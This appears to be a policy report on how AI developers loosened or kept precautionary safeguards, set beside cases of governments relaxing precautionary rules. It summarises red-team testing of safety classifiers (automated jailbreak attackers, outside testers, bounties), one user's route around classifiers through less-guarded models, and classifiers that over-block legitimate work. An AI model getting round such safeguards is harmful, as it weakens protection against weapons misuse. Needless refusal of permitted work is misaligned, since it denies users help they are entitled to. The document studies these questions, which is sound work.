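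Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by updating its launch figure for the share of sessions with a fallback at each release and breaking it down by subject. If the combined cybersecurity cut applied to all sessions, that share would have fallen from under 5% to under 0.8%, and Anthropic would have met the first of Mowshowitz's targets. This calculation assumes that every block was a cybersecurity block and that no session had more than one, so it only suggests that the target was within reach.

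### What Anthropic published about misses

Anthropic published its best evidence on misses in the Fable 5.1 system card, which also reports false positives. To measure false positives, the company took real cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how often each classifier would block them. This is a better comparison than blocks per session because every classifier is tested on the same traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of the defensive sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards.

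To measure misses, Anthropic tested the classifiers on examples of harmful requests, and Fable 5.1's got a perfect score. That is reassuring, but it also means the test is now too easy to reveal a small decline, so the attack tests are more informative. In one, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, see when it had been blocked, and go back to try something else. Anthropic updated this test and reran it on the older models as well as the new one, so the comparison was fair. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

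Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. That 1% is close to being a published miss rate. These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic achieved the September cut just by accepting more misses. The new permission to look for vulnerabilities gives attackers some help, but Anthropic disclosed that choice, so outsiders can debate it.

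Anthropic gave no comparable evidence for the August change to biology. It said the new classifier still "generally" triggered, but it gave no rate, comparison with the old classifier or result from outside attackers. The system card for Fable 5.1 didn't provide these either, since its chapter on how much the safeguards catch deals with cybersecurity. Publishing a rate would help an attacker very little, though there are good reasons not to publish examples of dangerous biology questions that a classifier missed. Anthropic had published comparable figures in its research on earlier classifiers.

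Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. A reader can test this claim by looking for the same measures as in September, namely both models' results against the same automated attacker and the share of harmful requests caught on a test hard enough to show a difference. September's results give no baseline for biology, so in that area the claim compares Fable 5.2's safeguards with ones that Anthropic had described only in words.

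### What stayed blocked

Anthropic loosened restrictions on the everyday parts of each subject but kept the specialised parts blocked. The August change left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore couldn't yet use Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research. It also blocked generating exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need these abilities to apply for Mythos, the version for vetted users.

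Anthropic is keeping the biology blocks because a question often doesn't reveal its purpose. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions could describe their work in the same terms, and even a better classifier can't tell the two apart if their text doesn't differ. Further retraining may therefore do little for professional biologists, even if it helps students and patients a lot.

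Users also lose more from each remaining block as the model improves, which a count of blocks doesn't measure. Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a security researcher whose request triggers the classifier in November gets no better help than in June. Meanwhile, the model behind the block has become much stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos rose from 61.7% to 76.3% on one cybersecurity test between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

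Anthropic published one measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance, though only for programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. paddo points out that the safeguards lowered Fable's score by those 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable's score includes the fallback model's results on blocked tasks, so programmers who haven't set up a fallback would probably see a larger drop. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's product page gives a gap of only 0.7 points, but that comes from a different test, which covers scientific research, so the two gaps can't show whether the safeguards' effect on performance shrank.

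### Does each stronger model start again?

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1. "Wider" probably means wider than the margin for Opus 5, a weaker model, because the system card mentions the margin just after a comparison with the safeguards on Opus 5. The choice therefore doesn't show that Anthropic went back to its June margin, which would be a reason to worry that each stronger model will bring back the original strictness.

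Within this family of models, greater capability didn't bring back the original strictness. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives at release than Fable 5 had at launch, and Fable 5.2 had fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Each was more capable than the model it replaced. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

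Anthropic tightened its restrictions sharply in June, when it first offered the public a model of a new class. There was no second jump in capability of that size over the next five months. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found modest improvements across the newest model's biology results and agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model above that threshold could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon, while one below it may still help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

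Crossing the threshold would give Anthropic a strong reason to impose broad biology blocks again. Something similar could happen in cybersecurity. In September the company judged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to its higher risk tier, which is for models that can run whole attacks on their own and devise new methods. The record so far therefore covers only gradual improvements. A laboratory that plans years of work around Fable should allow for the possibility that a later model will be stricter than the current one.

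### Evidence or commercial pressure?

The order of the changes partly fits the prediction that companies first loosen restrictions that affect many customers and carry limited risk. Interpreting a lab result became easier within two months, while virology was still blocked after five months. But false positives in routine coding also affected many customers at little risk, and Anthropic increased them in July and didn't reduce them for two months. The most likely reason is that the government had just taken the model offline over cybersecurity, which made loosening cybersecurity restrictions early look dangerous for the company.

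By September Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to loosen the restrictions. Axios reported that the company was widely expected to file for a stock market listing that month, and that OpenAI was rumoured to be preparing a new model, Astra. Customers had also been complaining about the blocks. But the September release came with the most complete results on misses of the whole period.

A company can have both a commercial motive and good evidence for loosening a restriction, and the evidence matters more in judging the decision. Outsiders can use the attack tests to judge the cybersecurity changes, whatever Anthropic's motives, but they still have to trust the company on biology, where the two cuts removed roughly nine in ten of the blocks.

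## What became of other promises to loosen AI restrictions

AI companies kept most of their promises to loosen well-known restrictions, but two important promises failed. Anthropic never settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections it adopted as a precaution in May 2025, and OpenAI shelved the adult mode it had promised ChatGPT users for December 2025. Each of the two depended on a single yes-or-no decision, whereas companies kept most of the other promises by loosening restrictions in small steps.

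### Claude Opus 4 and the missing verdict

Anthropic's safety policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model before Opus 4 had ASL-2, the baseline, under which Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added classifiers and much stronger security against theft of the model. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons, and for any model that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

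Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. It said at launch that it would keep testing, and that if the model was below the threshold, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". Its longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), added that the company might go back to ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also described this possibility to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, and said the company didn't want its safety measures to affect customers.

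Anthropic called the launch "a precautionary and provisional action". A reader quoted the phrase in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* and wondered how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from saying that it had. The two differed in May 2025 because a test result could still have ended the restriction.

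The closest Anthropic came to such a result was a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported scores of 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the Opus 4 group. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below the trial's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times.

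The trial couldn't show whether Opus 4 was above or below the line. Its 63% score fell short of the 70% needed (2.8 times 25%), but Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way. Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some steps. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attempts, and every plan in the trial had critical failures.

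Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about Opus 4 nine months after launch. It gave three reasons: it didn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A larger trial would have narrowed the 13-point margin but not removed any of these doubts. The condition for loosening was therefore much harder to meet than it sounded in May 2025.

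By February 2026 Anthropic was also requiring ASL-3 for every new model that it judged, from automated tests, to be at least as generally capable as Opus 4. It ran the expensive human trials only on weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all got ASL-3, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 got ASL-2. The precaution Anthropic took because it was unsure about Opus 4 had become the rule for that model's successors, and the distinction that puzzled the forum reader no longer made a practical difference.

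Under a new version of its policy, adopted that February, Anthropic puts less emphasis on formally deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, it wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the threshold for basic weapons help, and that it may analyse the question in less detail when it already has the necessary protections in place. This is a sensible way to manage risk, since good protections work whether or not a model passes the threshold. But Anthropic had promised to loosen the restriction if it got a particular answer, and it now had little reason to look for an answer.

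According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave notice on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Opus 4 and retired it on 15 June, less than thirteen months after launch. Few companies would pay for another long trial on a model they were about to withdraw, so an undated promise to loosen one model's restrictions can lapse when that model is retired.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic wrote that tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 "clearly showed" they were well below a threshold for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This doesn't settle whether ASL-3 was needed, because Anthropic had adopted it over what the model might do for a novice, and a model that is of little use to an expert can still teach a beginner a great deal.

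### What changed for users of the ASL-3 models

Anthropic did keep a more modest promise from the same launch, to continue refining the classifiers so that they disrupted legitimate work less. When it released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said in a passage quoted by CyberScoop that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since Opus 4. These figures imply a fivefold cut before Opus 4 came out, so most of the improvement happened before customers encountered the restriction.

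According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first research version of the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless requests. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues described refused 0.05% of such requests during a month of traffic on Sonnet 4.5. The second figure is 87% lower, but neither is the rate for Opus 4 at launch, which a customer in May 2025 would have needed as a baseline.

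The later system also added only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. It uses less because it first screens every exchange with a simple check on the model's internal calculations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. A company has a strong reason to end a restriction that adds almost a quarter to the computing its product needs. Most of that reason disappears when the restriction adds 1% and blocks one harmless request in 2,000. By keeping its promise to reduce false positives, Anthropic probably made the restriction more permanent.

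Anthropic exempted some customers from the classifiers altogether. By February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting government users with security clearances. Anthropic had tightened the process in November 2025 by exempting individual employees who needed it instead of whole organisations.

Anthropic also cut back a part of ASL-3 that users never saw. Its original plan included offline monitoring, in which slower and more accurate systems would review traffic afterward to help estimate how often harmful requests got through and how often the classifiers blocked harmless ones. By February it had made this work a lower priority because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". It still paid outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and generally ran a special round of this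 testing before any significant change to the classifiers. Bounties can show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how often anyone does in ordinary use. If Anthropic followed the same practice before it changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it has a result that would help outsiders judge that change.

The protection also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, where the company disclosed that the filters had been off for these conversations for eleven months. Contractors aren't the general public, but anyone deciding whether to loosen a restriction needs to know where it was in force.

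Some evidence suggests that ASL-3 did what Anthropic intended. In its September 2026 misuse report, the company described a researcher in a country it doesn't serve who spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were both under ASL-2. Anthropic judged that most of the help the researcher got was clerical. If it had moved Opus 4 to ASL-2, the researcher could have used a more capable model. This is one case, chosen by Anthropic, and the company doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm.

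The classifiers had become much more accurate within their original area, but people who use Claude for biology benefited only until Fable 5 arrived with much broader blocks.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version with a more expressive personality within weeks. He also said OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December.

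OpenAI kept its promise about personality that November by releasing GPT-5.1, which had a warmer default tone and more tone options. It is much harder to tell how far the company relaxed its handling of conversations about distress, because Altman hadn't listed the restrictions he meant, and a friendlier tone doesn't show that the model will discuss more subjects.

OpenAI delayed the adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, and then stopped giving a date. A spokesperson said the second delay came because engineers had higher priorities, such as making the model more intelligent and improving its personality (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults", the spokesperson said. Later in March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research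 on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the reasons reported at that point, which were more serious than competing priorities. Engineers struggled to get explicit material reliably from models they had trained to avoid it. When they added sexual content to the training data, the models also described illegal acts. Advisers warned that users might form unhealthy attachments. Some employees doubted that the work fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a reputational risk with "relatively small upside".

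OpenAI's method of guessing users' ages also got about one in ten wrong in internal tests. That figure has the same weakness as a block rate published without a miss rate. If 100 of every 1,000 users are children, a 10% error rate could mean that the system mistakes 100 adults for children and lets no child in, which would annoy many paying customers. It could also mean that the system mistakes all 100 children for adults, which would make it useless. OpenAI would need separate error rates for adults and children to know how close its system was to either case.

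Altman had set a date before OpenAI had a reliable age check, and when the date came, the company chose to break its promise. That was better than releasing the feature on time with an unreliable age check. OpenAI would have done better still to promise the feature once the age check met a stated standard, so that customers knew what they were waiting for.

The investors' objection is close to the rule that a company lifts a restriction only if the revenue exceeds the expected cost of being blamed. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so another scandal could have been very expensive. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive, but the reporting doesn't establish whether they were. This matters to anyone still hoping for the feature, because a better age check would remove the safety objection without increasing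 the revenue. As of 26 March 2026, OpenAI had set no new date.

### Three older cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale. It promised to discuss the decision publicly in six months, and did. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), came out on 5 November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it could only judge from the weaker versions, and some misuse would have been hard to spot. But two graduate students had published their own version of the full model in August, so by November waiting did little to protect the public.

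Microsoft and Google restricted their products after launch, in response to embarrassing failures, but they also promised to loosen the restrictions. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023 and found that very long conversations could confuse it. Some users had received hostile or bizarre replies. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five turns, each a question and an answer, and said it would explore raising the limit as it received feedback. It raised the limit to six turns four days later and to 30 by June.

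Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people on 22 February 2024, after it had produced historically inaccurate pictures such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. The company promised to improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped this would take a couple of weeks. Google began restoring the feature at the end of August, first for paying users in English, but continued to block realistic images of identifiable people and any images of children.

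### The outcomes compared

The table applies the five questions to each promise and includes Fable 5 for comparison. "Partly" covers conditions too vague to check and dates given only as estimates. For an undated promise, "kept" means only that the company loosened the restriction.

| Promise | Date? | Condition? | Public measure? | Named decision-maker? | Consequence for failing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
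| GPT-2: reconsider withholding the full model (2019) | Yes, for a review | No | No | No | No | Kept |
| Bing: allow longer conversations (2023) | No | No | Yes, the limit itself | No | No | Kept |
| Gemini: restore images of people (2024) | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Kept late, with limits |
| Opus 4: remove or adjust ASL-3 if unnecessary (2025) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Never decided |
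| Opus 4: reduce false positives (2025) | No | No | Partly | No | No | Kept |
| ChatGPT: more expressive personality (2025) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Kept |
| ChatGPT: adult mode (2025) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Dropped, March 2026 |
| Fable 5: narrow the classifiers (2026) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Kept so far |

None of the companies accepted a consequence for failing to keep its promise. Only Opus 4 had anything like a named decision-maker, since Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who makes the final judgement on what its capability tests show. The Opus 4 promise also had the clearest condition of the eight, but it is the one that nobody resolved. A condition helps only if the company can realistically find out whether it has been met and somebody has to report by a set date.

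The size of each step seems to have mattered more than the wording of the promise. Microsoft could raise Bing's conversation limit by one turn, watch what happened, and then raise it again or reverse the change. OpenAI could do something similar by releasing larger versions of GPT-2, though it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded. With each small change, the companies learned things they couldn't have learned by leaving the restriction as it was. Anthropic had much less room to learn this way with Opus 4, because moving from ASL-3 to ASL-2 would have removed the classifiers for everyone at once.

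Bing's limit was also unusually easy to check, because any user could count the turns in a conversation. Users could have noticed if Microsoft had claimed to loosen the limit without doing so. Most users have no such way to tell whether a company has changed a classifier.

An unresolved promise like the one about Opus 4 does users little harm when the classifier blocks so few harmless requests, but it may make companies warier of adopting strict rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a company that can never loosen its rules can't risk adopting strict ones. He also thinks that AI companies relax their rules too easily, especially when they have a release waiting. To avoid both problems, a company has to be able to decide whether a rule should be loosened, even when the answer is unwelcome.

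### Do these cases fit the prediction?

Bing fits the prediction that companies loosen restrictions sooner when they affect many customers and the potential harm is limited. Microsoft raised the chatbot's five-turn limit within days. Almost any user could reach that limit, and a strange reply does limited damage. ASL-3 also fits the prediction, as an opposite case, because it affected very few harmless requests and the harm Anthropic feared was a pandemic.

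Gemini doesn't fit the prediction well. Many people wanted pictures of people, and a historically false picture injures nobody, yet Google took six months. Google probably needed that long because it had to repair the feature, whereas Microsoft only had to change a number. The prediction is about what companies want to do and doesn't account for how long the engineering takes.

The prediction could be made to fit the adult mode whatever happened. The mode would have been available to a great many adults, which suggests a quick release, but investors expected little revenue from it and the lawsuits had made any mistake more damaging, which suggests the opposite. Anyone who knows the outcome can choose the facts that make the prediction look correct. A fair test would rate, when the company makes its promise, how many customers are affected and how severe the harm could be.

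A widely resented restriction that lasted for years with little at stake would have counted against the prediction, and none of the eight cases fits that description. But such a restriction is unlikely to appear in a collection of famous cases, because journalists write about a chatbot limit in the week it appears, and few report two years later that it is still there.

### What a proper count would need

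Companies kept six of these eight promises, counting Google's, which it kept late, and Fable 5's, which has been kept so far. These are famous cases, which could make companies look either better or worse than they are. Missed dates and dramatic bans that are later reversed attract attention, while slightly more permissive classifiers and promises that companies quietly forget mostly go unnoticed. Even if the eight were a random sample, the result would be consistent with companies keeping anywhere from about 35% to 97% of such promises.

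To get a reliable figure, researchers would have to list the promises before checking what became of them. They could go through every launch post, system card and help page that the main developers published over two years, and record each statement that a restriction might be loosened. Help pages matter because they contain small promises that nobody reports. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, for example, tells blocked users that the filters "are still being refined". The researchers would then answer the five questions for each promise and check the outcome at fixed times, such as six and twelve months after launch.

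Researchers would also have to measure the restrictions on their own, by sending the model the same harmless questions from launch day onwards, because companies rarely publish refusal rates that can be compared over time. This would show whether users could do more, but not whether more harmful requests were getting through. To measure that, the researchers would need the company's data or permission to attack the system.

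Finally, researchers would need a rule for models that companies retire before deciding whether to loosen their restrictions. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months after releasing it, and Opus 4 lasted slightly less time, so this will happen to many promises. Researchers should count them as unresolved, because leaving them out would make companies look more reliable than they are.

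## How often governments relax precautionary rules

Government records don't give a rate at which temporary precautions are relaxed, even though governments publish their rules and have added and removed precautions for much longer than AI companies have. US agencies amend most of the rules they finish reviewing, but they study few of them closely, and many of the amendments only tidy up text or paperwork. When governments have relaxed a serious precaution, they have taken anywhere from a few years to nearly forty.

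### Why rules might only accumulate

Higgs set out his ratchet thesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of the US government. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes a passage in which Higgs divides each crisis into five stages. Government grows slowly during the normality before the crisis, grows very fast during expansion and stays large during maturity. It shrinks during retrenchment, but never to the size it would have reached without the crisis. When normality returns, it grows again from this higher level.

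The American railways went through all five stages around the First World War. In August 1916 Congress put a clause in an army spending law that let the president take over transport in wartime, and the government used it to seize the railways in December 1917. It ran them for the rest of the war and returned them to their owners in March 1920. But the law that returned them gave federal regulators more control over rates and routes than they had before the war, and Congress didn't remove most of the rate controls until 1980.

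Higgs argued that government stays larger after a crisis partly because people's beliefs change. They get used to the government's new powers and credit those powers with ending the crisis, as he thought Americans wrongly credited Roosevelt's policies with ending the Depression.

The thesis is a weak guide to any single restriction because it concerns the total size of government, which can rise while individual rules end. The United States, for example, ended wartime price controls and rationing within about two years of the Second World War. The cause of the growth is also hard to establish. The Independent Institute notes that by conventional measures the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, but voters might have wanted much of that growth anyway as they became richer. To separate the effect of the crises from that of rising incomes, Higgs would have had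 to know how government would have grown without the crises. A power that outlasts its crisis may also still be useful. Lanke, who finds the thesis compelling, asks whether the country would have survived its crises with a smaller government.

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Bardach and Kagan explain how the rules inspectors enforce can accumulate without a great crisis. After an accident or a scandal, officials write a rule to prevent another. They make it detailed so that inspectors can't go easy on careless companies, but it then binds careful companies too. Enforcing even a pointless rule protects an inspector from blame if something goes wrong. The companies bound by a rule are the most likely to ask for its removal, and officials distrust their motives.

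Their evidence came largely from interviews with inspectors and businesses, who are more likely to remember an absurd rule than one that works without trouble. Inspectors may also be less strict than the written rules suggest, since someone with too many rules to enforce will probably ignore some. Later research does support the basic observation. Hinterleitner (2023), in *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, found that several separate lines of research conclude that governments adopt more policies than they abolish. But these studies mostly count policies without examining what they say, so they would miss a government that kept a rule but made it much milder.

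### What agencies do when they review their rules

Every US president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review their existing rules. Carter's 1978 order required agencies to consider whether each rule was still necessary, how many complaints it had drawn and whether technology had changed. The later reviews often coincided with political events. In *Learning from Experience*, a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, Aldy (2014) points out that Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush started their reviews when they took office. George H. W. Bush began his in an election year, and Bill Clinton's came in the first year of a Republican Congress. All of these reviews led agencies to rescind some rules, though some of those changes might have happened without a president's order.

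A 1980 law also requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect small businesses. Aldy reports that two large agencies review only the rules they had predicted would have such an effect. They therefore skip the rules whose effects they underestimated, which most need review.

Barack Obama's drive to review existing rules, which began in 2011, has the best data. Agencies planned more than 650 reviews. By August 2013 they had completed nearly 250 actions, over 90% of which changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. Some of these changes could have made rules stricter. ACUS's *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* records that Obama's order asked agencies to find rules that were "insufficient" as well as those that were too burdensome. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted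 just under 100 actions that reduced burdens, or about 40% of the completed actions and 15% of the reviews planned.

Aldy also looked for signs that the reviews had caused the changes. He took the first five rules that each of eight agencies had listed in its 2012 progress report, which gave him 37 because one agency listed only two. By September 2014 the agencies had issued final rules on 25 of them, but only 14 of the 25 mentioned the review. Agencies had probably been working on some of the others already. He then checked the 134 rules with the largest economic effects in two annual reports to Congress. Eight came from reviews, and none included a plan for checking later whether it had worked.

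Many of the early changes dealt with paperwork or duplication. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped applying its spill-prevention rules to milk containers, where they overlapped with Department of Agriculture rules. That change does little to show that agencies relax precautions once they learn that a danger is smaller than they feared.

An agency has to measure what a rule does before relaxing it on that ground. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, searched for studies that had measured the costs and benefits of federal rules after they took effect, and found adequate ones for only five. All five came from the road safety agency, which routinely collects the data such studies need. Studies of air bag rules proved useful because they showed that the original estimates had overstated how well the bags worked and understated how many people wore seat belts.

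Pérez and Prasad (2020), in *The Role of Public Participation in Retrospective Review of Regulations*, list weak incentives, scarce resources and difficult methods as the obstacles to retrospective review. Officials may also be attached to rules they wrote, or see a revision as an admission of error. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between the goals of reviews and the institutions that carry them out. The office that wrote a rule may know best how to improve it, but it is a poor judge of whether the rule should exist. Aldy suggests giving that job to other officials, and AI companies could do the same with their safeguards.

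In *Moving Forward with Regulatory Lookback*, Coglianese (2013) concluded that efforts to review existing regulations before Obama's had "never taken root". He wanted the White House to give agencies guidelines for reviews, require agencies to plan them, and prompt agencies to carry them out.

### What the deregulation orders of 2025 removed

In early 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove ten regulations for every new one. *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the official account from the White House's regulatory office (OIRA), reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 new regulations for the 2025 fiscal year. It puts the savings at $211.8 billion.

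Most of this was housekeeping. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the actions were guidance documents, letters and internal papers, and that most of the other 218 removed obsolete text. For instance, the Department of Agriculture deleted tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier. The counting method also favoured a high ratio, because any action that saved money counted as a removal, while a new regulation counted only if it was significant.

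By mid-2026 agencies had completed more substantial removals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) lists 64 recently completed rules with large economic effects. The administration classed 25 as deregulatory, 12 as regulatory and the rest as neither. Some of the 25 ended precautions that were still in force, such as tighter limits on hazardous air pollution from power plants. But at least three removed rules that courts had already struck down, including a ban on agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, so those removals changed nothing for the people the rules covered.

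The order set the ratio of removals before anyone had examined the rules, so the number removed can't reflect evidence about them. Evidence could still have guided which rules were removed, and there is nothing wrong with deleting obsolete ones. But the official accounts report only the costs saved, not any protection lost.

A few decisions also account for most of the claimed savings, so the totals are a poor measure of how many rules agencies relaxed. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) attributes much of the roughly $1.1 trillion claimed so far in fiscal year 2026 to a single rulemaking.

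The orders have had a clearer effect on new rules. Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, compared with 129 in 2024. Part of that fall is normal, because agencies hurry to finish rules in a president's last year, but 43 is still fewer than in Biden's or Obama's first year.

### Recombinant DNA: broad relaxation in eight years

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. Scientists at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned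 some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment.

NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1978 and again in 1980. By 1982 researchers could do most of these experiments under ordinary laboratory precautions.

New evidence had made the harms that scientists originally feared look much less likely. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened bacterium most researchers used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Scientists also tested a bad case directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into the bacterium and exposing mice to it. They found the modified bacterium far less infectious than the virus itself. The guidelines allowed this experiment under the strictest containment. The hot stove effect was therefore weaker here, because researchers could study the danger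 while the restriction was in place.

NIH also had a standing committee to advise on the guidelines, so there was always a body that could consider proposed changes. The scientists whose work was restricted were well organised, and some sat on the committee. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the relaxation was more political than it looked. In her account, the discussion focused on epidemics and overlooked the risks to laboratory workers, while scientists tried to prevent legislation. Her criticism of who made the decision is fair, but the Falmouth conclusion about epidemics has held up well.

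### Blood donation: nearly forty years

In 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. Thousands of people had caught HIV from transfusions and clotting products, and the first test for the virus, licensed that year, missed recent infections.

By the early 2000s blood banks could test for HIV's genetic material, which cut the period when an infection could go undetected to roughly ten days. A lifetime ban was far longer than a ten-day window required, but the FDA kept the ban until December 2015, when it asked men to wait a year after their last sexual contact with a man. The agency cut the wait to three months in April 2020. In May 2023 it dropped the separate rule for gay and bisexual men, and blood banks began asking every donor the same questions about recent partners and sexual practices.

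The lifetime bar made it hard to study a shorter wait among American donors, so the FDA relied partly on evidence from Australia, which had moved to a one-year wait by 2000 without a measurable increase in risk. After the 2015 change, researchers monitored American donations and found no significant rise in new HIV infections among first-time donors. Britain and Canada moved to individual assessment before the United States did.

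Gay rights groups had campaigned for years against the ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, and the main blood banking organisations called for a change in 2006. But any mistake would harm patients who depended on donated blood, and many people with haemophilia had already died of AIDS. In 2010 a federal advisory committee called the policy "suboptimal" but voted 9 to 6 to keep it while researchers gathered more evidence, with no deadline for a final decision.

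The FDA made the April 2020 change during a severe blood shortage caused by the pandemic. It said that recent data supported the shorter wait, but it probably acted that month because of the shortage.

### Airport shoes and liquids: about twenty years

US airport security began checking shoes more closely after a man tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, and in 2006 it required passengers to take their shoes off. The government ended that requirement in July 2025, citing better technology but giving no test results. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* notes that officials counted the change as a $25.4 billion saving, but that documents supporting the figure were not readily available.

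The 100-millilitre limit on liquids dates from 2006, when police foiled a plot to blow up transatlantic flights. According to JOE's *London Heathrow makes major rule change*, it was meant to be temporary. Airports could relax it safely only once they had scanners that produced three-dimensional images of bags. Heathrow began trials in 2019. CAPA's *London Heathrow Airport completes security technology upgrade across all terminals* (2026) reports that the airport finished installing the machines on 23 January 2026, at a cost of £1 billion. Passengers there can now carry liquids in containers of up to two litres.

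Heathrow's new scanners are comparable to a more accurate classifier in an AI safeguard. The old rule had also created a lot of work. IET's *Heathrow finally scraps 100ml liquid limit after £1bn scanner upgrade* reports that at least 60% of the bags rejected at checkpoints needed a hand search because passengers had left liquids inside.

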